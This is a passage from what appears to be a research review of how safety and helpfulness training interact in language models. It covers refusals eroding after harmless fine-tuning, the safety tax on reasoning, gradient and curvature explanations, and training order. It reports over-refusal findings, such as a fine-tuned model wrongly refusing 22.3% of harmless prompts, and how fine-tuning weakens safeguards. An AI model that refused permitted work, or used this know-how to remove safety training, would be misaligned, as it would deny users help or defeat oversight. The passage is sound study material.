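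Helpfulness training produced no gain on average, so the low persistence of helpfulness does not show that safety training erased one. The denominator of the formula, 2.21 − 1.48, consists entirely of helpfulness that safety training removed, and a persistence near zero means that earlier helpfulness training gave almost no protection against that loss. Although the gap in persistence was large, the order of training had little effect on the final scores, which differed by 0.11 points on safety and 0.04 on helpfulness.

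Safety training lowered helpfulness by about 0.7 points, while helpfulness training raised safety by 0.13. This is weak evidence of a one-directional tradeoff because the two kinds of training were far from equally strong. Safety training raised the safety score by about a point, but helpfulness training did not raise the helpfulness score at all.

The choice of pairs may partly explain why helpfulness training did so little damage to safety. Responses were scored from 0 to 3, and the two in a pair had to differ by at least 2 points, so the rejected response in a helpfulness pair always scored 0 or 1. An agent that notices missing information and offers the user clear options typically scores 2 for helpfulness, so the training could not discourage this behaviour unless the evaluator scored it unusually low. The training could even reward the behaviour by preferring it to an outright refusal.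 In the safety pairs, acting at once on a risky request typically scored 0 or 1, which made it a natural rejected response, so safety training encouraged caution directly.

Across all training runs, changes in safety and helpfulness were negatively correlated (R² = 0.77). Much of this correlation probably comes from the contrast between two groups. Models whose training included safety generally became safer and less helpful, while models trained only for helpfulness changed little on either measure. The tasks themselves do not require this tradeoff. In the attempts that supplied the training data, the two scores were almost unrelated (R² = 0.01), and an agent could score 3 on both by using its tools to find a safe approach before acting.

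### Chat models after harmless fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of general instructions, and both models gave more harmful responses afterwards. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how repeatable this result is. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples from each set, leaving out any that concerned safety, and repeated every run with five random seeds. They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests.

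Both models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests after training on each dataset, but the size of the increase varied with the random seed. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. A researcher who ran each method only once could easily mistake a gap of this size for a real difference between methods. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the versions released before instruction tuning, so it is unclear how much safety training they had originally received.

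Safety can also decline when fine-tuning works as intended. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), training a small multilingual model to summarise news in one sentence improved its summaries but raised its rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 4.5 percentage points, as judged by an automated safety checker. Training on a general instruction dataset raised the rate by 14.1 points in one run.

The damage varies with the starting model and the task. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded more often against Llama-2 and Mistral after fine-tuning on maths, sentiment classification or code. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that similar maths training reduced safety more sharply in Mistral models than in Qwen models.

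Later training stages run by a model's developer can reduce safety much less. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested successive released versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench requests. Supervised fine-tuning for chat lowered this to 3.0%, and the rate was 3.9% after DPO and reinforcement learning. On a second test, AILuminate, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% and then rose to 9.8% over the same stages. The final model thus kept nearly all of the improvement on SORRY-Bench and 84% of it on AILuminate. However, the later stages may have included safety examples, so these results don't isolate the effect of helpfulness training.

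Safety training can also make chat models less helpful, so in chat each kind of training can damage the other goal. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B fully answered only 24.0% of the harmless prompts in XSTest after ordinary supervised safety training, although the original models readily answered such prompts.

### Why the results differ

The biggest difference is probably what counts as safe. Asking for a missing dose helps an agent complete its task, so helpfulness training need not undo the habit. Plaut suggests that a safety-trained agent may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness. Nearly all fine-tuning examples, however, contain only requests the model should answer, so they show the opposite of refusal. Plaut also cites two 2025 studies in which further training made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests, so refusals can weaken in agents too.

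The starting models also differ. Chat studies usually begin with a model that refuses harmful requests and check whether the refusals survive. Plaut had planned to do the same, but the starting models proved unsafe because they tended to act at the first opportunity instead of looking for missing information. Plaut had therefore only just added the safety that persisted. About 85% of the safety gain also survived when measured against the starting models, so the choice of baseline matters little here. But these models were already fairly helpful, so they may have had less to learn in the second stage than a chat model does when trained on a new task.

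A third possible cause is the training method. Supervised fine-tuning has no term that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, whereas DPO constrains the model to stay near a reference model. Plaut argues that this constraint cannot explain why safety persisted, because the same constraint allowed a much larger change in the first stage. DPO also does not always preserve safety, since Latif and colleagues found that it raised the rate of unsafe answers in both the chat and reasoning versions of OLMo 3.

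Supervised fine-tuning does not have to cause severe forgetting. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. Reducing the learning rate and batch size lowered the score on the new task by about one point but preserved an average of 9.3 more points across nine earlier abilities. Only two of those abilities concerned safety, so the average does not show how well refusals survive gentler training.

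Harmlessness also outlasted helpfulness when Bhandari and colleagues used DPO on HH-RLHF, so chat models do not always lose safety more easily than helpfulness. No study has varied these factors one at a time. A useful start would be to fine-tune Plaut's safety-trained agents on ordinary instructions such as Dolly, then check whether they still ask for missing information and whether they still refuse harmful requests.

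### Reasoning and safety damage each other

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, show damage in both directions. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied three reasoning models that other developers had built from the same 32-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Qwen model. They fine-tuned each one for five passes on 1,000 safety examples, using two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful request with the same short thought and a refusal, while SafeChain contains longer reasoning written by another model.

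The table shows the results for one of the three, s1.1-32B. Reasoning accuracy is the average over tests of competition maths, other advanced maths and graduate-level science. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
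| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy much less but removed only half of the harmful answers. In another model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on the science test by 8.1 points without improving safety, as harmful answers rose slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

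These results are not cross-effects as defined earlier, because the safety training started from the reasoning models rather than the original model. Huang and colleagues also had no neutral control. DirectRefusal teaches a model to think briefly as well as to refuse, so training on equally brief thoughts about harmless questions might also have reduced the model's accuracy.

Some of the safety loss comes from using a chain of thought at all. Qwen3 models can answer with or without one, using the same weights. Latif and colleagues compared the two modes in models of four sizes and found that using a chain of thought raised the rate of unsafe answers at every size, from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) found that the internal directions associated with correct reasoning and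 with safety were weakly but consistently opposed in two other models.

### Safety data in the model's own words

Rewording safety examples can greatly reduce the damage they do to a model's reasoning, which suggests that safety and reasoning don't inherently conflict. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rewrite each example's thought and answer in its own words before training on them. If a rewrite rambled or commented on the instructions, they used the original text instead. Training on the original DirectRefusal data lowered the model's average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten data lowered it only to 48.7%. The average safety score was nearly the same, at 99.5% with the original data and 96.3% with the rewritten data.

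The rewriting probably replaced DirectRefusal's single fixed thought with varied ones, so it may have changed more than the wording. On STAR-1, a dataset whose examples already contained varied reasoning, rewriting recovered only 3.4 points.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, used no outside examples. Before each harmful request, they added an instruction telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. The model also answered harmless requests without the instruction. A separate safety model filtered out unsafe responses, and the researchers trained the original model on the rest, with the instruction removed. This can work because a model that complies with harmful requests can often still produce a well-reasoned refusal when told to. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

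| Training | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 0.8% | 74.5% |
| DirectRefusal | 33.1% | 32.0% | 74.3% |
| ThinkSafe | 9.6% | 2.8% | 77.2% |

The best evidence that the source of the responses matters comes from training a model on another model's safety data. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning accuracy barely changed after training on its own safety data (64.9% before, 64.4% after). When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a model of similar size, produced the data by the same method, Qwen's accuracy fell by 22.6 points. The goal and procedure were the same, so the responses themselves must have caused the damage.

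Unfamiliar data do not always cause damage. Qwen3-1.7B found the STAR-1 examples much less predictable than its own responses, with a perplexity of 7.35 against 1.55 (lower means more predictable). Yet training on STAR-1 left its reasoning accuracy at 65.0%. The number of weights updated also seems to matter. DirectRefusal barely affected Qwen3-4B's reasoning when the ThinkSafe researchers trained only a small set of added weights. It lowered reasoning scores by 31 and 39 points in experiments by Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues, who updated all the weights but also used different models.

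Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, attribute the tax to conflicting gradients. They trained models on safety and reasoning together with reinforcement learning. Whenever the two gradients conflicted, they replaced the safety gradient g_s with

g_s − [(g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

where g_r is the reasoning gradient. This removes the part of the safety step that would raise the reasoning loss to first order. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while average performance on maths, coding and general knowledge slipped from 65.5% to 64.8%.

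The gradient correction can explain only a little of this success. Without it, the model scored 2.5 points lower on a maths test and 1.2 points lower on a coding test. Ordinary reinforcement learning for safety alone also lowered scores by only 3.8 points on average. Reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it has just generated, so this small drop is consistent with the results on self-written data. Protecting the model's reasoning did not preserve its helpfulness. Even after Sun and colleagues added harmless requests to the training, the model wrongly refused 22.3% of harmless test prompts, up from 4.7% before safety training.

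Using familiar responses also reduces the damage that helpfulness training does to safety. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions, the resulting model was far less harmful than one fine-tuned on the original answers. Together, these results suggest that the damage comes from the training data rather than from an inherent conflict between safety and helpfulness. Training a model on its own responses changes its existing behaviour less, so it is less likely to disturb anything else. A low learning rate may help for the same reason.

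### Answering safely instead of refusing

OpenAI's safe-completion training changes the training goal itself. Refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's intent, so whether it answers depends heavily on how the request is phrased. Yuan and colleagues describe two requests for the same details of a circuit for igniting fireworks material. The refusal-trained model o3 fully answered the more technically worded request and refused the blunter one.

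Safe-completion training begins with supervised examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, general guidance without operational details, and a refusal that gives reasons and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward described earlier, which is the product of the helpfulness and safety scores. Suppose a dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general guidance scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the most helpful reply that is still safe. Helpfulness here includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal.

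In the controlled comparison with refusal training, automated graders found that safety improved on dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and was about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Among safe responses, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use requests and by more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, helpfulness rose by about half a point with no loss of safety. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated a third fewer responses as clearly unsafe.

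The large gain on malicious requests is partly due to how Yuan and colleagues defined helpfulness. Their scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, general safety advice 2 and useful alternatives 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two by adding advice or alternatives to a refusal, without giving the user any more of what they asked for. The gains on benign and dual-use requests are smaller, but they are better evidence that the model became more useful.

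OpenAI's released models show the same pattern. GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, and its safe responses were also more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is stronger evidence about the training method. Neither comparison tested models after further fine-tuning. Safe completions might survive fine-tuning better than refusals because they already resemble helpful answers, as an agent's clarifying questions do.

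## How harmless fine-tuning damages safety

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it answer harmful requests. Researchers have looked for the cause in the gradients, the curvature of the losses and the data. A conflict between the fine-tuning goal and safety is a poor explanation, because a model can answer every question in an ordinary instruction dataset and still refuse to help with a crime.

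These possible causes should produce different patterns of damage. If the gradients conflict, the new examples push the parameters directly against safety, so the damage should begin with the first steps and disappear once developers remove the conflicting examples. If curvature is the cause, the first steps may do almost no harm, and the damage should speed up as the parameters move further from their starting values. If unfamiliar data are the cause, the damage should depend on how much the new answers differ from the model's own, so training a model on its own answers should be nearly safe.

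### Conflicting gradients

Goals can interfere even when their gradients hardly conflict. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models to solve maths problems accurately, clearly and concisely at the same time. The cosine similarity between the goals' gradients was mostly zero or above, and it drifted towards zero during training. Yet Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 53.5% accuracy when trained for accuracy alone and only 35.9% when trained for all three goals with equal weights. Bhandari and colleagues likewise found little direct opposition between gradients in sequential DPO.

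Lu and Jiang also prove that a small training step improves a goal if answers with a higher combined score tend to score higher on that goal too. Answers with a higher combined score almost never tended to be less accurate, yet accuracy still fell from an early peak of about 50% to 36%. A rule based on a single step did not detect this damage. The result is only indirect evidence about safety, because on the one safety dataset in the study, the harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training and stayed there. Noise in the gradients also pulls their measured similarity towards zero.

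In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two published methods to find harmless examples whose gradients should conflict least with safety. They then fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the released model and two copies with extra safety training, on small sets of either these examples or random ones. The table shows the percentage of requests the models answered from HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful requests.

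| Starting model | Before | Random examples | Low conflict, He and colleagues' method | Low conflict, Guan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| Trained on 256 safety examples | 0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| Trained on about 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Guo and colleagues describe the damage from low-conflict, random and high-conflict examples as comparable, but they give no figures for the high-conflict sets. In five of the six comparisons, low-conflict examples did 9 to 29 points less damage than random ones. Conflict therefore affects how much safety a model loses. But the models lost most of their refusals even with low-conflict data, so conflict, at least as these methods measure it, does not seem to be necessary for the damage.

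The training in this experiment was harsh, which may have hidden some of the data's effect. It also lowered the released model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA instead of updating all the weights, the MMLU score stayed at 68.2% and the model answered only 2.4% of harmful requests, fewer than before.

The choice of examples mattered much more in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which relied mainly on LoRA. The study used gradients to give every example in two harmless datasets a risk score, then fine-tuned three models on sets of 1,000 examples. With one version of the score, models trained on the lowest-risk sets answered at most 4.7% of harmful requests, while the highest-risk sets damaged safety far more. The two studies used different tests and judges, so their percentages aren't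 directly comparable. But they suggest that whether gentle training on harmless data damages safety depends on the data, while harsh training damages it with almost any data.

Filtering a large dataset has helped less. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) started with Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers. After training on the rest, 37.0% of attacks on Qwen3-1.7B succeeded, compared with 47.7% after training on the full dataset. Removing the same number of examples based on their content barely helped (47.3%). Most of the vulnerability remained after gradient filtering, so the removed examples cannot account for all of it.

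The gradients for this filter came from a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, yet the filter also worked for Llama and Olmo models. Part of the risk therefore seems to come from the examples themselves, not from one model's geometry. Reddy and colleagues also describe work by He and colleagues (2024), in which harmless examples selected by their gradients did far more damage than randomly chosen ones.

### A path that bends towards damage

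A gradient that does not push against safety at first may still lead there later. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, derive this from three conditions:

1. Safety depends on a few directions in parameter space. A small move along them changes the model's safe answers a lot, and a move in any other direction hardly changes them.
2. Fine-tuning begins almost at right angles to these directions.
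3. The fine-tuning loss is curved so that its gradient turns towards them as the model moves.

They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how quickly a model's answers change as its parameters move. If the starting model is optimal for safety, moving the parameters by a small δ raises the safety loss by about ½ δᵀFδ. This is the curvature term from the earlier discussion of training order, with F in place of the Hessian.

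Springer and colleagues then follow the model along a gradient flow, which is plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps. After a short time t, the parameters have moved by

δ = −t g + ½ t² H g + smaller terms

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the start. By the second condition, the term −t g has almost no component in the sensitive directions. By the third, H g does have one, so the movement in those directions grows with t². The safety loss grows with the square of that movement, and hence with t⁴.

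A model with two parameters, u and v, shows how this works. Suppose the safety loss is 50u², the fine-tuning loss is −v + 0.1uv, and both parameters start at 0. The first step of fine-tuning changes only v, which doesn't affect safety. But as v grows, the term 0.1uv gives the fine-tuning loss a slope in u, which moves u to about −0.05t² after training time t. Without that term, u would stay at 0 and safety would not be damaged. The safety loss is about 0.125t⁴, which is 0.008 at t = 0.5, 0.125 at t = 1 and 2.0 at t = 2. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by sixteen, whereas it would multiply it by only four if fine-tuning moved u at a steady rate from the start.

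The loss of safety is inevitable, as Springer and colleagues claim, only if the third condition holds, which they assume rather than derive. Their proof covers the early part of training under gradient flow, whereas developers normally use Adam. They also assume that the starting model gives ideal safe answers, although they say weaker conditions are enough. The formula ½ δᵀFδ has an error proportional to the cube of the total distance moved. Early in training that error is of order t³, which can outweigh the t⁴ term, so the t⁴ law also holds only if the cubic terms are negligible.

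Their experiments support the first condition. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some concentration was certain, but the non-zero eigenvalues also declined steeply.

Springer and colleagues also computed an overlap score by putting a model's actual weight change into the formula for the safety loss. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, ranging from dialogue summaries to bad medical advice and openly harmful answers. When all the weights were updated, the score separated the bad advice from the ordinary data. However, it did not flag one selected subset of Alpaca that did about as much damage as the bad advice, and with LoRA it had no clear relation to harmfulness. The score also can't show whether the weights followed a curved path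 during training, because it is computed only from the finished weight change. Springer and colleagues consider the curvature calculation that would test the third condition too computationally demanding.

Some of their results also count against the idea that harmless fine-tuning inevitably damages safety. An AI judge rated Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The average was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or school maths.

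### How the damage develops over time

Wang and colleagues took measurements throughout training, which allow a rough check on the fourth-power law. They first found the directions in which safety training and training on harmful answers each move a model's parameters. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly and measured how its parameters moved along each direction. The parameters moved quickly along the harmful direction at first and more slowly later, but hardly moved along the safety direction.

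The safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the period of fast movement, then dropped below 1. This result fits better with the idea that a model tolerates changes within a safe region, and its refusals fail once it leaves, than with the theory of Springer and colleagues. Their theory predicts a steep curve that resembles this late collapse, but it requires movement towards damage to start slowly and speed up, and here it started fast and slowed down. The pattern also varied between models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost safety more evenly when trained on Alpaca.

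This is consistent with the theory, because the harmful direction need not be one of the sensitive directions in F. The harmful direction may also include a general habit of answering whatever the user asks, since Wang and colleagues found it by supervised fine-tuning on answers to unsafe prompts, which teaches that habit too. Harmless fine-tuning teaches the same habit, so it should move the model somewhat in this direction even if the two datasets have nothing else in common.

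### From recognising harm to refusing

Guo and colleagues agree that safety depends on few directions, but they find that safety training makes those directions flatter. In their measure of curvature, the largest eigenvalue accounted for an average of 49% of the total for refusals and 27% for science questions. After training on about 10,000 refusals, the largest eigenvalue for refusals fell by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers.

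Harmless fine-tuning then made the middle layers even flatter, but in part of the final layer it raised the curvature for refusals by a factor of 11.2, compared with only 1.2 for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, and that the damage lies in the late layers that turn this recognition into a refusal, a step they call routing.

The curvature figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. Guo and colleagues computed them from squared gradients on refusals. These gradients shrink as a model assigns refusals higher probability, so the measure would fall as a model learns to refuse and rise as it stops refusing. The sharpening could therefore result from the lost refusals rather than cause them.

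Another experiment has a similar problem. Guo and colleagues copied the safe model's final-layer activations, at the point where the answer begins, into the damaged model. This restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal words over compliance words. But a model computes its next word directly from its final layer, so copying those activations was almost certain to restore the preference.

Their other evidence is better. They decoded each layer's activations into words, as if that layer were the last. After harmless fine-tuning, refusal words still gained strength through the later layers, but words that begin a compliant answer gained more. Without any retraining, starting the reply with a fixed refusal phrase lowered the share of harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. A short phrase can't teach a model what is harmful, so the models must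 have kept much of what they needed to refuse.

Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero after the smallest fine-tuning runs, and 50 were enough after runs on 5,000 examples. Scores on general knowledge tests mostly held up, though scores on one reading test fell by 10 or more points in two cases. Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so the repaired models may also have refused many harmless requests.

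### Training a model on its own answers

Fraser and colleagues found far less damage when Llama-3.2-1B was fine-tuned on its own answers than on the original ones. They changed only the answers, keeping the questions, weight compression, LoRA settings and number of passes through the data the same. If fine-tuning as such were harmful, both sets of answers should have led to similar damage.

Fine-tuning on the model's own answers did less damage with both the Alpaca and the Dolly questions, across five random seeds. With the Dolly questions, the model was safer after one pass than before training, and it ended only slightly less safe than it started. Neither dataset covered topics new to the model, so Fraser and colleagues attribute the damage to the content or format of the answers.

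This is good evidence that the data matter, but it does not rule out curvature. When a model generates answers according to its own probabilities, the average gradient on those answers is zero at the start of training. Training on them should therefore change the model's weights little, and under every account of the damage, a model whose weights hardly change stays safe. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one copy of the model on its own answers and another on the original answers until the weights of both had moved equally far, then compare how often the copies refuse.

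### Reasoning and shared neurons

Training on maths problems can also weaken refusals, and one study suggests that the reasoning in the answers is responsible. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models on GSM8K, the school maths problems mentioned earlier. The share of harmful requests that the models answered harmfully rose by about five percentage points on average. As a control, they trained models to copy information from the same problems instead of solving them. This left the share almost unchanged (−0.05 points), so exposure to the wording of maths problems does not explain the rise.

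The kind of reasoning also mattered. A language model rewrote the worked solutions in two ways, one that took shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, and one that avoided them. The solutions with shortcuts did more damage in seven of the eight models. But as in Fraser and colleagues' experiment, the versions may also have changed the models by different amounts. Copying is easy, and a model that already does it well receives small gradients.

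To find the link inside the models, Yan and colleagues switched off neurons that mattered for refusals. This raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.3 points and lowered maths accuracy by 18.2 points. Switching off randomly chosen neurons lowered maths accuracy by 7.3 points. Some neurons therefore appear to support both refusals and maths. As with the conflict-entangled neurons that link fairness and privacy, this overlap cannot show which goal will suffer more.

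They also built a measure of competition for these neurons, which is high when training shrinks their activity on harmful requests and raises it on maths problems. Across eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, the measure had a correlation of 0.89 with the loss of safety. The correlation was 0.71 in two other models and 0.30 in a fourth. With so few checkpoints, even 0.71 is barely distinguishable from chance.

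### Shallow safety and reversion to pretraining

Two other explanations concern how safety training changes a model. According to Wang and colleagues, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that it mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Ji and colleagues, in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a fine-tuned model reverts towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining used far more data than fine-tuning.

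The effect of the fixed refusal phrase fits the shallow account well. If the opening words largely decide whether a model complies, then supplying the opening words of a refusal should restore many refusals, and it did. The effect also fits the routing account, and the two accounts may describe the same weakness. Guo and colleagues measured the model's internals only at the start of the answer, so they can't show whether safety is any deeper later in the answer.

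Reversion is also compatible with routing. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent harmful content in pretraining and to refuse only afterwards. Reverting towards the pretrained state would then remove the refusals but leave the model able to recognize harmful content. But reversion alone does not explain why some harmless datasets do much more damage than others. The data must at least affect how far the model reverts.

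### Which explanations can hold together

The explanations based on unfamiliar data and on curvature can easily be combined. The data determine how far and in what direction the model moves, and the curvature of the safety loss determines how much that movement damages safety. This would explain how the same data can be safe with LoRA but damaging when training updates every weight, as Guo and colleagues found.

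Gradient conflict is only a partial cause of the damage. The risk scores and the filtered Tulu 3 data show that it predicts some of the damage, but the low-conflict datasets rule it out as the whole explanation. It is harder to reconcile with the curved path that Springer and colleagues describe, because a training run that starts at right angles to the directions that matter for safety cannot also start with a strong push against safety. Different datasets could still work in different ways. Training on bad medical advice could push against safety immediately, while training on maths problems could drift towards the damage later.

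Two disagreements are sharper. Springer and colleagues treat changes in the geometry of safety during fine-tuning as a minor correction, but the elevenfold sharpening that Guo and colleagues report, if real, is far too large to be minor. Springer and colleagues also conclude that better data cannot solve the problem. The low-risk sets and the self-written answers are evidence against this, because both left models nearly as safe as before, or safer.

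None of these studies was designed to test whether the damage is one-directional, but the figures from Guo and colleagues allow a rough comparison because both kinds of training started from the same models. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 refusals lowered its MMLU score from 68.6% to 63.1% and its score on easy science questions from 82.2% to 72.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the losses were 0.5 and 2.8 points. Harmless fine-tuning of all the weights raised the share of harmful answers from 6.2% to about 75% in Llama and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen. Safety therefore suffered much more than knowledge did. But the harmless fine-tuning also lowered all three knowledge and reading scores in both models, so it is a poor proxy for training that makes a model more helpful.

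## Choosing the order in which goals are trained

Developers who expect later fine-tuning to damage a model's safety can move safety training to another stage or protect its effects during later stages. Researchers have made five main recommendations, each based on an assumption that may not hold for a given pair of goals.

| Recommendation | Premise |
|---|---|
| Train the easily lost goal last | Training for it does little harm to the goals trained before it |
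| Train the persistent goal first | Later training will leave it mostly intact |
| Put safety into pretraining | What a model learns early survives the later stages |
| Train all goals together | One model can learn them all, and separate training causes the damage |
| Require a minimum of safety before optimizing helpfulness | Some level of safety is enough, and developers can measure it |

With only two goals, the first two recommendations always give the same order. For example, if harmlessness is easily lost and helpfulness persists, both put helpfulness first. Practical advice still conflicts because the evidence is mixed on whether safety persists through later training. It did in Plaut's agents when they were later trained for helpfulness, which supports training safety first. But chat models usually lose some of their refusals under later fine-tuning, which is a reason to leave safety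 until last.

Joint training avoids having to choose an order, but it can somewhat reduce performance on each goal, as it did in Tanwar and Atanasova's small reward models. Bai and colleagues found that larger models combine the two goals more easily.

Order may also matter less in practice than in experiments. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues compared almost 30 trained models with the checkpoints they started from in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025). They counted the questions each model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and lower than earlier research on sequential training had suggested. But they tested knowledge and reasoning, not refusals, which may be easier to lose.

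### Priority in a conflict

Deciding which goal should win in a conflict does not settle which goal to train first. *Position* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "priority order" among helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that changes with the situation. For example, harmlessness would come first in education and helpfulness in creative work. The definition covers both the relative importance of the goals and their "execution sequence", so readers could easily mistake it for a training schedule. But the same model may serve both a school and a novelist, and the order in which it was trained is the same for both.

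A developer who prioritizes safety could reasonably train for it first or last. Training for safety first does not by itself protect it, because an ordinary second stage trains for helpfulness with no check on safety. The developer has to build the priority into the training objective, the data or the final choice of model.

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, put it in the data. They start from a standard two-step problem:

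1. Make the model as safe as possible, or safe enough to reach a set level.
2. Make it as helpful as possible without falling below that level.

They argue that developers can't carry out these steps literally with a language model, because training isn't guaranteed to find the safest possible model. Their method, Self-Priority Alignment, has the model write several answers to each prompt, score them for harmlessness and helpfulness, and then write an improved answer. The method then forms pairs of answers and marks the more harmless one in each pair as preferred, using helpfulness only to break ties. The model trains on all the pairs in one stage.

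With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the method raised the harmlessness score given by GPT-4o from 9.62 to 9.90 and the helpfulness score from 5.23 to 7.14. But it can still trade helpfulness for safety on unfamiliar prompts. When the researchers tested the same kind of model on WildGuard, a dataset it had not trained on, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29 while helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26.

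The pair rule is also stricter than a safety threshold. Suppose the required harmlessness score is 8. One answer scores 9 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness, and another scores 8 for harmlessness and 9 for helpfulness. Both are safe enough, so the second would rank higher under a threshold because it is more helpful, but the first ranks higher under the pair rule because it is more harmless.

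In many pairs, putting safety first doesn't change which answer wins. A filter keeps an improved answer only if it beats every original answer on both scores, so any pair that includes an improved answer has the same winner on both goals. Part of the method's success may therefore come from training on better answers rather than from putting safety first.

### A theory of task order

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, derive ordering rules from a simple model. In each task, hidden factors s produce both the inputs and the correct outputs:

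x = A s, y = B s

The matrices A and B differ between tasks. A network with one weight matrix W predicts y as Wx and learns the tasks one after another, training fully on each. Learning a new task changes the weights to

W_new = W_old (I − P) + W_task

where P projects onto the input directions that the new task uses and W_task solves that task. The new task overwrites everything the network had learned along those directions and leaves the rest alone. The last task therefore ends with no error, while earlier tasks lose whatever depended on the overwritten directions.

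When there are many more inputs than hidden factors, the average total error after the last task is

‖ C_out^½ (I − (I + U)⁻¹ C_in) ‖²

C_in contains the similarities between the tasks' inputs, C_out contains the similarities between their outputs, and U is the part of C_in above the diagonal. The rows and columns follow the training order, so reordering the tasks changes U and usually changes the error.

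For example, suppose tasks X, Y and Z require the same outputs from the same hidden factors, but their inputs differ. The input similarity is 0.3 between X and Y, 0.5 between X and Z, and 0.8 between Y and Z. Before training, the total error is 3. The formula gives these final errors:

| Training order | Final error |
|---|---|
| Y, X, Z | 0.014 |
| X, Y, Z | 0.035 |
| Z, X, Y | 0.084 |
| Z, Y, X | 0.162 |
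| X, Z, Y | 0.173 |
| Y, Z, X | 0.206 |

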